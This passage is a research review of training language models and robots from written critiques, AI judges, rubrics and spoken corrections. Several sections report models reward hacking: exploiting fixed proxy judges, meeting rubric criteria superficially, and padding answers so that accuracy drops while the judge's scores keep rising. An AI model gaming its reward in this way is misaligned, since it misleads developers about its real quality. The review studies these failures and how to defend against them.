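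In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the model gave the "+ 1" in its code a probability of 0.8 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after, the advantage of that token is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. Most other tokens have an advantage near zero, because the feedback hardly changes their probabilities. The method is on-policy distillation, but the teacher is the same model after it has read the feedback, instead of a stronger model. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, so the extra computation is small.

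In the main coding experiment, the feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and one of the model's own correct solutions, if it had found any. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% on 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The method still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages into a single number for the whole answer, so the feedback helped even without credit for individual tokens, though token-level credit improved results further.

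The size of the lead is less certain. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with the same size of model in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. GRPO scored about 44.1% and self-distillation scored 47.5%, which is half the earlier gap. The researchers reported the best score reached during training, which may explain some of the difference between the two tests.

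Models still need to be good enough to use the feedback. Self-distillation's advantage over GRPO shrank with smaller models, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it did worse than GRPO. Scheurer and colleagues ran into the same limit, but by 2026 an 8-billion-parameter model could overcome it on coding problems.

When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change freely along with the student, training eventually broke down, and the best score before that was 36.1%. Keeping the teacher close to its starting point raised the best score to 50.6%. Showing the teacher its original attempt next to the feedback made it more likely to repeat the mistake, and the trained model did worse.

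### When every attempt has failed

Critiques are especially useful when no attempt succeeds, because GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on coding problems where the starting model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. When the model trained on the error messages from a single problem, it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as when it just tried again.

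GOLF, a method from Huang and colleagues, puts several failed answers and their critiques into one prompt and asks the model for revisions. If every original attempt failed but a revision succeeds, the revision replaces one of the failed attempts in the group, so the model has a success to learn from.

On open-ended chat and writing tasks, GOLF needed fewer than half as many steps to match the final score of ordinary training on rewards. It also beat an earlier method that revised answers one at a time using only critiques. GOLF averaged 50.2 with Llama and 69.3 with Qwen, compared with 40.9 and 67.0 for the earlier method.

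The critiques accounted for only part of this. Removing them lowered the average score by 18.9% on open-ended tasks and by 4.9% on maths. Keeping them but showing only one failed attempt lowered it by 12.2% and 6.6%, respectively. On maths, the other failed attempts therefore helped at least as much as the critiques, even though the critic could see the correct answer.

### Refreshing a judge with expert comments

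Experts have limited time, which may be better used to train a judge than to comment on every answer. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using 1,000-word stories written by Qwen3-8B. Another copy of the same model assigned the rewards as a proxy judge.

Ye and Benton paused training every 500 to 800 steps to get the expert's written assessments of new stories, because the policy soon learns to exploit a fixed proxy. They fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce these assessments, including the final scores, and then resumed training.

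They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that each method recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S - S_0}{S_{\text{expert}} - S_0}$$

Training on the expert's own scores throughout raised the expert's average score for the model's stories by 39 points on a 100-point scale. Refreshing the proxy achieved about 80% of that gain, or 31 points, with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments, and all of it with three times fewer. Using the proxy without any expert comments achieved only 8% of the gain.

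Putting the expert's guidance into the proxy's prompt, without fine-tuning, used 50 times fewer assessments but closed at most 35% of the gap. In another test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, fine-tuning the proxy closed the whole gap with ten times fewer assessments.

Ye and Benton trained a proxy only on the expert's scores, using as many assessments as in their largest run, and the policy learned to exploit it within 200 steps of every refresh. A proxy trained on the expert's comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores with the same amount of data.

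These are some of the best comparisons of critiques and scores, because the same expert supplied both. But the proxy trained on comments wrote out an assessment before scoring, while the score-only proxy produced a number directly. Reasoning before scoring may account for part of the difference in results. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

### Better information or a better teacher?

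The expert in that study was Claude Opus, a much stronger model than the one writing the stories. Critiques in Song's experiments came from a model with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, and Huang's came from the same large model. This makes it harder to know what a written critique adds, because a strong critic can put the solution to a puzzle into its comment, giving the learner something close to a demonstration. Song's control with only "correct" or "incorrect" shows that the words helped, but not whether they helped by diagnosing the error or by giving away the answer. A comparison with a learner trained on the large model's own solutions would help, but the main results don't include one.

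Human experts may also be less convenient than Claude because they get tired, disagree, and mention whatever they noticed first, while a model can write a thousand detailed assessments overnight in a consistent format. Scheurer's data collection and human evaluations cost $40,000 and produced 5,000 comments on summaries of at most 48 tokens. Writing a better summary of that length may take little longer than explaining what is wrong with the original.

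Critiques can also be wrong, and some methods handle errors better than others. Suppose a critic wrongly says that the late order will arrive on Tuesday. Scheurer's method selects the revision that follows the comment most closely, so the mistake can become a training target. In Song's self-distillation, a separate reward scores the revision, and if the wrong date lowers the score enough, training makes that email less likely. Hübotter's update doesn't include this check, so the model would move towards "Tuesday" because the comment makes that word more probable.

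Hübotter's coding feedback comes from running tests, which reliably show whether the code failed. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may still misread the cause of an accurate error message. The survey also reports that models get worse at correcting themselves when the critic misses the same errors as the writer.

A reward protects against bad critiques only if it is independent of them. On Huang's open-ended tasks, one model supplied both the critiques and the rewards, so it could recommend a mistake and then reward the learner for making it. A direct test would mix deliberately wrong critiques into the training data and measure how many of the errors the learner picked up. None of the results above measures this.

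Hong and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on a stronger critic. They trained models to judge which of two answers is better, using the HelpSteer3 data, in which human annotators explain each choice in a sentence or two. One version learned only from whether its final verdict matched the annotator's. The other learned by self-distillation from a copy of itself that was given the annotator's reason.

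The annotators' reasons helped most on questions of taste and emphasis. For the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.7% on chat answers and from 71.8% to 78.5% on factuality, where a judge has to put accuracy ahead of persuasive writing. On one maths test, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 81.4%. In chat the judge first has to decide what matters, which the annotator's reason states, whereas in maths the standard is already clear and the judge only has to apply it carefully. The words the judge used to name and define its criteria made up 16.7% of its text but accounted for 44.4% of the training signal.

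Copying the reasons too closely hurt performance. The annotator's reason made the teacher much surer of one particular word, such as "readability", at some positions, and spread its probability over several suitable words at others. Hong and colleagues dropped the 70% of positions where the reason had increased the teacher's certainty most, and trained on the rest. Accuracy on chat rose further, to 80.5%, and the maths score recovered to 84.2%. The method still relies on annotators naming what decided their choice, and a reason like "the first answer is better overall" adds almost nothing to the label.

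## How do rubrics and AI judges produce feedback?

In most of the experiments on critiques, a language model wrote the critiques. A model can also make comparisons in place of a person, and developers then train on its choices as they would on a person's. Rubrics change the form of the feedback as well as its source. A person or, often, another model writes the criteria, and an *AI judge*, a language model that assesses outputs, checks each draft against them.

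### Replacing the human labeller

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful using a short list of written principles, the constitution, in place of human labels of harm. Anthropic wanted the assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. Written principles also let developers change the objective without collecting new labels.

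The first stage produces demonstrations. The developers start with an assistant that people have already trained to be helpful, and give it requests meant to draw out harmful answers. Suppose one asks for an email that tricks a customer into giving up a refund, and the assistant writes it. The developers' software picks a principle at random and prompts the assistant to criticise its answer using that principle, then rewrite it. After several rounds, the assistant might decline to deceive the customer and explain why. The developers fine-tune a model on the final revisions.

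In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and another model judges which better fits a principle chosen by people. The judging model's probabilities become the label, so the label can record a preference of 80 to 20, whereas a person's click records only the winner. Anthropic trained a preference model on these comparisons of harm and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it as the reward.

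This second stage became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI labels with human ones on the same tasks. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of answers passed with AI labels and 76% with human labels. Both methods used comparisons of whole answers, so the experiment isolates the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels, which reduced performance on these tasks little or not at all.

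Developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe AI feedback as a routine part of training. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses a newer, much longer constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that compares its own answers using rubrics, some written by the company's staff. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes a judge that uses a separate rubric for each prompt in general tasks. These brief accounts don't give the share of feedback that still comes from people.

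### Turning marks into a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the best-known account of rubric rewards, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to extend reinforcement learning to questions where no program can check the answer. They collected about 20,000 of these questions in medicine and 20,000 in science.

GPT-4o wrote the criteria for medicine, and o3-mini wrote them for science. For each question, the model read a reference answer and listed an average of 7.5 criteria for a good response. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. An essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and an important one is that it explains why doctors correct the acidosis only partly at first.

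A judge, GPT-4o-mini, then marks each criterion as met or not. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and its mark cⱼ is 1 when the response ŷ to prompt x meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric for the late-order email gives five points for making no promises the company can't keep, three for stating the new date in the first two lines, and two for apologising only once. A draft that meets the first and third criteria but leaves the date until the end gets a reward of (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. Stating the date in the first two lines would raise the reward to 1.

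Training used GRPO, with 16 answers to each question, and the policy received only each answer's total score. An answer that met only the first criterion scored 0.5, and so did one that met only the other two, although each failed the criteria the other met. The judge's marks showed which criteria an answer failed, as a critique would, but adding them up discarded that information.

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score from 1 to 10, which gave the best results overall. Such a judge could decide that a late date hardly matters in a three-line email but ruins a long one. Fixed weights don't allow this, but they do let a developer see how much each criterion contributed, which a single score doesn't.

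### How well rubric rewards work

The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model. The medical test, HealthBench, has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science test, GPQA-Diamond, has difficult multiple-choice questions. The best rubric method achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. It did slightly better than a judge that could see a reference answer. Using the same four generic criteria for every question, such as "concise and to the point", did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

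A smaller experiment separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. It trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
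| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the judge with a reference, but the gap in their table is 0.3 points. Using the reference to write the rubric added about four more points, and model-written rubrics then did as well as human-written ones.

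In another test, removing the hand-set importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the labels seem to have added nothing. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so using more criteria mattered more than weighting them.

### Learning to write the rubric

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary comparisons, pairs of answers with the preferred one labeled, to train a model to write rubrics. This rubric writer sees only the prompt and produces criteria. A judge then reads the criteria and both answers and picks a winner. The rubric writer earns a reward of 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer and 0 otherwise. It therefore learns to produce criteria that help the judge reproduce the recorded choices,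 even though nobody wrote down the reasons for them.

The judge also needs training, but training it and the rubric writer at the same time would force each to adapt to the other as it changed. A good rubric might receive no reward because the judge misapplied it. The researchers therefore trained the judge first with the rubric writer fixed, then trained the writer with the judge fixed, and repeated the cycle.

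With two 8-billion-parameter models, this method averaged 74.8% on a set of tests for judges. A similar system whose rubric writer and judge had only supervised fine-tuning scored 70.1%, and prompting the untrained model to do both jobs scored 58.9%. Training the writer before the judge in each cycle lowered the method's average to 72.4%. In one test case, a user mentions armed conflict and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One competing judge chose an answer about armed conflict, and another reached no decision. The first requirement in the learned rubric was that the answer address thumb wars directly, and the judge using it chose correctly.

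Reinforcement learning with this judge also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of instruction following and general helpfulness from 46.8 to 55.4. Training the same model with RM-R1, another reasoning judge, raised the average to 52.3.

### Is a rubric a robot's linear reward in words?

The robot that learned from pushes scored a path by multiplying each feature, such as the mug's distance from the laptop, by a weight and adding up the results. A rubric adds up marks in the same way. In both cases, the engineer has to choose which properties count, and training can optimize only for those properties.

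In robot learning, an engineer chooses measurable features and writes code to calculate them, and the robot learns from people how much weight to give each one. A rubric describes its features in words, and a language model detects them. This lets a rubric include features that are hard to program, such as whether an email sounds sincere, but the model can make errors that a distance calculation can't. The rubric's weights are often set by hand rather than learned.

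Suppose a manager compares two drafts that both avoid false promises. The first puts the date first but apologises twice, and scores 8 out of 10 on the rubric above. The second apologises once but gives the date late, and scores 7. The manager prefers the second. With a step size of 1, the update for preference pairs described earlier would lower the date's weight from 3 to about 2.3 and raise the apology's from 2 to about 2.7. The second draft would then score higher, whereas with hand-set weights the first still would.

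Learning weights is harder when every prompt has its own rubric. A robot may use the same weight for distance on every trip, but a criterion about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate may appear only once in the dataset. Developers could still learn a weight for each category, such as "essential", because the categories recur. HelpSteer2's human ratings avoid the problem by using the same five attributes for every answer. Instead of learning weights, Xu and colleagues' system learns which features to list and lets the judge decide how much each one matters.

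Despite the similarity, rubrics for language models don't seem to have come from robot learning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these rubrics, traces the concept to educational measurement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of criteria as rewards to *Constitutional AI*. Neither account includes robot learning. Weighted sums are also too common to be evidence of a connection, since teachers have long used them to mark essays.

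The resemblance still helps predict where rubrics will fail. A linear reward lets success on one feature compensate for failure on another, so a robot could make up for a spill by moving fast enough. Likewise, an email that makes a false promise can earn half the points in our rubric. A rubric can also leave things out, just as a robot's features can.

### When the judge gives credit by mistake

AI judges have biases that don't depend on the content of an answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They also found that judges could favour longer answers, and saw signs that some favoured their own answers.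 Current models are much stronger, but developers still take precautions against these biases.

Bias from the order of the answers is the easiest to correct. Xu and colleagues have their judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and average the results. An answer that wins both times gets a reward of 1, and one that wins only when it comes first gets 0.5. This doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

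A rubric gives the judge a narrower question, which seems to help weak judges most. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge, the resulting policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without.

A judge's small errors become more serious once a policy trains against them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two different judges, then had a panel of three frontier models from different companies mark the same answers on the same rubrics. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% of both.

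Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and measured what share of this new credit all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes, so a judge that judges 83% of criteria correctly may not be good enough.

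The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires the email to give the new date and the reason for the delay. A judge might accept an email that gives only the date, infer a reason that the email never states, or accept a general remark about deliveries as the reason. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

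These results cast some doubt on the earlier medical gains. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to grade them on HealthBench, so part of the 31% gain may come from lenient grading. Lenient grading is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the later experiment the model trained with GPT-4o-mini genuinely improved on HealthBench for 200 steps before losing a quarter of that gain. Scores on the multiple-choice science test also don't depend on a judge's opinion.

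One remedy is to let a program check whatever it can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Huawei, applies this to questions about images. If a criterion concerns a specific value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The model can't see the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. A judge marks the remaining criteria without seeing the image, because a judge that could see it might work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it. For the late-order email, a model would extract the date and a program would compare it with the company's records.

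Failing an essential criterion also reduces the whole reward to zero, so an email with a false promise would receive no reward, however well it met the other two criteria.

The researchers tested the judge on answers designed to mislead it:

| Setting | False credit when there was no final answer | False credit on adversarial answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| No program to check values | 15.1% | 21.2% |
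| Correct values visible to the model | 15.7% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in every setting, so testing only on those answers would not have shown the difference. Even the full method gave false credit to nearly a fifth of adversarial answers.

Yu and colleagues used these rewards to train a vision-language model with 30 billion parameters. On each of three training sets, it beat a version rewarded only for correct final answers. The average scores over 15 benchmarks were 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4. The model scored 73.5 before this training. The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, so all the trained scores are probably slightly high.

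### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

A policy can also learn to satisfy a criterion superficially. If many rubrics reward a "well-organized" answer, a model can open every response with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that fixed criteria encourage this because a trick that works once keeps earning the same reward.

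Researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. On difficult HealthBench questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Strictness alone would make the stronger judge's scores lower throughout, but it wouldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rose.

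To fix this, they ignore a random part of each rubric at every step. In our email example, one step might reward only the promise and the date, and the next only the promise and the apology. (The real method always keeps at least three criteria.) Within a step, all answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A trick aimed at one criterion then no longer raises the score every time.

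Near-duplicate criteria weaken this defence. If three criteria measure clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Removing them as a group raises that to one in two.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, removing about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions, and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The score still declined, but more slowly. On science questions, it fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 in the ordinary run. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5% would have given a better model than continuing with either method.

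A developer needs some way to recognise that peak, and the training judge's score doesn't reveal it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no other judge. The policy writes answers y with the rubric C in its prompt, then calculates how likely it would have been to write them without it:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

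Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The value is normally below zero, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write the same way with or without the rubric. In all four main runs, its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. It is much cheaper than running three frontier judges, but it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a bad rubric.

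### Criteria that nobody wrote

Even a perfect judge would reward a bad email if the rubric left out what was wrong with it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with their stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% when they were not.

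After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual accuracy. The rubrics help explain these changes, because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. A model can gain points by adding a fact, and it loses few if the fact is wrong or irrelevant.

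The same would happen to our email if its rubric also gave points for the order number, a contact address, the refund policy and a discount code. A long email with all of them would score higher than the three clear sentences the customer wanted.

The panel's opinion without a rubric isn't ground truth either, because the judges are models, and people with a medical question may value completeness more than the judges do. But any preference the judges had for longer answers would have favoured the trained model, whose answers were much longer, so their verdict against it is more convincing. The evidence linking the decline to the missing criteria is only correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and they trained each model once.

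Adding criteria about what to avoid made no difference to the score in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. They suggest that models struggle to write useful criteria of this kind because they must predict how another model will fail. Writing them should be easier after the failures appear. Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, a research assistant whose developers add negative rules during training as the policy finds new exploits. *MetaRubric* (2026) also revises criteria and their weights in response to the policy's errors, while keeping the original requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.

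Robots get such corrections naturally, because a person will keep pushing an arm whose features omit something that matters. In rubric training, the developer has to arrange them, for instance by having people compare some of the answers without looking at the rubric.

### Whose judgement is left?

When one model writes the rubric and another applies it, human judgement enters earlier and less visibly. In *Constitutional AI* it enters through the principles, and in Xu and colleagues' method it enters through any human choices in the comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues use reference answers in place of experts, although stronger models wrote some of those answers. Yu and colleagues have several frontier models propose criteria and merge them. They list this dependence on frontier models as a limitation, because training does not improve the models that write the rubrics.

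Rubrics have the advantage that people can read them. A manager who sees the criterion "offers a refund" can delete it before training, which is impossible with a preference encoded in a reward model's parameters. But this helps only if someone reads the criteria, and the medical dataset alone has about 155,000. At one minute each, checking them would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

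Two example rubrics printed by Gunjal and colleagues contain errors that could distort scoring. A science question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably meaning emulsifiers. The model that wrote the rubric copied the word and labelled an explanation of immulcifiers as important, so an answer could lose points for saying they don't exist. In the bicarbonate rubric, one pitfall reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidosis too fast. The method that adds up marks gives points when an answer meets a pitfall criterion, so pitfalls need positive wording, such as "avoids misinformation". A judge that took this pitfall literally would reward an answer for leaving the risks out.

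A person can catch errors like these without checking every criterion. Reading a random sample would show how common they are, and the reviewer could spend longer on the criteria with the most weight. Some criteria also depend on decisions that no model can infer from a reference answer. For example, a company decides whether its customer-service assistant may offer a refund without a manager's approval, and the rubric will reflect that decision only if someone at the company adds it.

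## Which kinds passed from language models to robots?

Critiques, AI judges and written criteria all have counterparts in robot learning. Researchers let people correct robots in words before large language models were available, so the idea of language feedback for robots didn't come from those models. Robotics gained models that can identify what the words refer to and evaluate an attempt when nobody is watching.

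### What pretrained models changed

Suppose a robot arm scores paths by their distance from a laptop and their height above the desk. An engineer can write a grounding function that links the word "higher" to the second feature, but the robot can't use "keep it away from my computer" until someone links that phrase too. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 interface that let people state a preference about each feature, but it worked only with features that engineers had designed and users could interpret.

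A pretrained text model already represents "computer" and "laptop" as similar, and a vision-language model can find the laptop in a camera image. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, show how much this pretraining matters for scoring robot videos. Their model, built on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in scenes it hadn't seen. Its rank correlation with the true order was 0.64. A 500-million-parameter network trained on the same million recordings, but without a pretrained vision-language model, scored 0.01. The smaller network did no better than chance, though the difference in size may explain some of the gap.

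However, Bıyık points out that these models were trained mostly on videos of people, with few robots, so they have to generalise from human hands to grippers.

### Corrections in words

*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) divides control between two policies. A high-level policy chooses a short instruction based on the scene, such as "move the mug left", and a low-level policy carries it out. If the arm heads for the laptop, the user can say "go around the laptop", and the low-level policy follows that instruction instead. The system saves the correction and later fine-tunes the high-level policy to give the same instruction without the user's help. This is similar to DAgger, except that the user provides corrections as sentences instead of movements. The user can only ask for movements that the low-level policy has already learned.

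Hirota and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern California, use words to learn a reward. The user watches one attempt and says how the next should differ, for example "further from the laptop". To interpret such comments, the researchers first train one encoder for trajectories and another for sentences. Each training example is a pair of trajectories, A and B, with a sentence l describing how B differs from A, whether or not anyone would want the change. The encoders learn to make this probability high:

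$$P(l \mid A, B) = \sigma\left(\psi_l^\top(\phi_B - \phi_A)\right)$$

Here φ_A and φ_B are the vectors for the two trajectories, ψ_l is the vector for the sentence, and σ turns the result into a probability. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and φ_B − φ_A = (0.5, 0). Then "further from the laptop", with vector (1, 0), has a probability of 0.62, and "higher", with vector (0, 1), has a probability of 0.5, which is no evidence that B is higher.

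The robot then adds the sentence's vector to the vector of the trip the user has just watched. The sum represents an imaginary trip that is like the real one but further from the laptop. The reward model learns from two kinds of comparison, both using the Bradley-Terry formula. The imaginary trip should score higher than the real one, and higher than the imaginary trips that other comments would have produced. The user could have said "slow down" but mentioned the laptop, so distance probably matters more to them than speed. The second comparison builds this pragmatic reasoning into the training loss. Using an imaginary trip also removes an obstacle to treating a critique as a comparison, because nobody has to produce the improved version.

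In a study with ten people, each participant taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon near a pan, once with 20 comments and once with 20 comparisons. Comments took 11.3% less time per question, including typing, because participants watched one attempt instead of two. Participants also gave higher ratings to the behaviour the robot learned from comments. Nine called comments time-efficient and one said this of comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six). According to Bıyık's overview, learning from comments is almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons in wall-clock time. That gain is much larger than 11.3%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

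This method still uses hand-built features. To train the study's encoders, the researchers generated sentences about three properties they had chosen: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. Hirota and colleagues say the model is limited to objects that appeared in this training. They also say the method can't yet handle comments that don't specify what should change, such as "Be careful around that stove."

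### Explaining a takeover

A takeover shows the robot a better movement but not which property of the movement mattered. A comment can name the property but may not show how much of it is enough. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) collect both by having the person take control, correct the robot and describe the reason, such as "keep the mug away from the laptop".

A vision-language model finds the relevant objects in the camera images, and the software represents each one as a set of points in three dimensions. The model then writes a short program that calculates a cost from these points:

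$$C = G\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}})$$

The gate G is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. C_correction measures how badly a movement violates the correction, C_task measures how far the robot is from finishing the task, and λ sets the balance between them.

The person's correction is used to test the program. The gated correction cost, G × C_correction, must be higher on average just before the takeover than during it. If it isn't, the vision-language model revises the program. The threshold for steering the robot in future is the lowest gated cost recorded just before a takeover while the gate was open. This assumes that the person stepped in because the cost had reached that level. If the recording starts before anything has gone wrong, the threshold may be too low, and the robot will then correct itself needlessly.

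The vision-language-action model never changes. In use, it proposes several short movements, and the system predicts where each would take the points. Suppose C_correction is the number of centimetres by which the mug comes closer than 20 centimetres to the laptop, C_task is the remaining distance to the coaster in centimetres, and λ is 0.1. A movement that passes the laptop at 5 centimetres and ends 40 from the coaster has a total of 15 + 0.1 × 40 = 19. One that passes at 18 centimetres and ends 50 from the coaster has a total of 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7, so the robot chooses it because its total is lower.

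On three tasks with a real arm, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average after three to six corrections per task, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. On a simulated task with a coffee mug, success reached 84% after eight corrections. Human-gated DAgger reached 28%, although the paper is inconsistent about whether it received the same number of corrections or three times as many. Either number of corrections is small for a method that fine-tunes the whole policy.

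Two other baselines help explain the result. OLAF (2023) has a vision-language model choose better actions for the moments before a takeover, then trains the policy on them. Bahety and colleagues' version generally did worse than human-gated DAgger because the chosen actions were often inaccurate. The other baseline had a vision-language model write rewards from the task description alone, which did not prevent problems such as collisions. So the model seems better at expressing what a correction was about than at choosing movements or predicting what could go wrong.

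The researchers also tested whether one correction would carry over to ten new scenes. They deliberately drove the arm towards a coffee machine's steam handle, and the program detected and prevented the collision every time. But all ten trials contained the failure, so the test didn't measure false alarms.

### Models that judge robot attempts

RL-VLM-F (2024) applied AI feedback to robots. A vision-language model compares images from the robot's attempts and picks the one that better fits the task description, and its choices train a reward model. Language model developers use the same procedure, with text instead of images, when an AI judge replaces a human annotator.

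Later systems usually score a single attempt. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, explain that a robot has little to learn from during a long task if the only signal is success or failure at the end. A progress score can rise as the arm brings the mug towards the coaster and fall if the arm drops it.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models as judges of 2,831 robot recordings. Each model scored the end of an attempt from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. A score of 1 means no visible change towards the goal, 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained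 for robotics. Accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes, and no model was best on all of them.

This rubric is written in words, but its five levels are the same for every task. Only the instruction is task-specific, and the score depends only on the final state. If the instruction is "put the mug on the coaster", an arm that carries the mug over a laptop's keyboard and sets it on the coaster should score a 5. A rubric written for this task could include a criterion about avoiding the laptop, just as rubrics for individual medical questions include criteria specific to each question, but the judge would then have to watch the whole movement.

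Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them to judge robot performance has few failures to learn from. Lee and colleagues created failures from existing videos. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a poor attempt at putting it on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. When they trained their 4-billion-parameter model without these examples, its error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But on recordings of real failures and successes by robot policies, the error was about 0.80 with or without the artificial failures. The artificial failures therefore helped mainly on test examples made in the same way.

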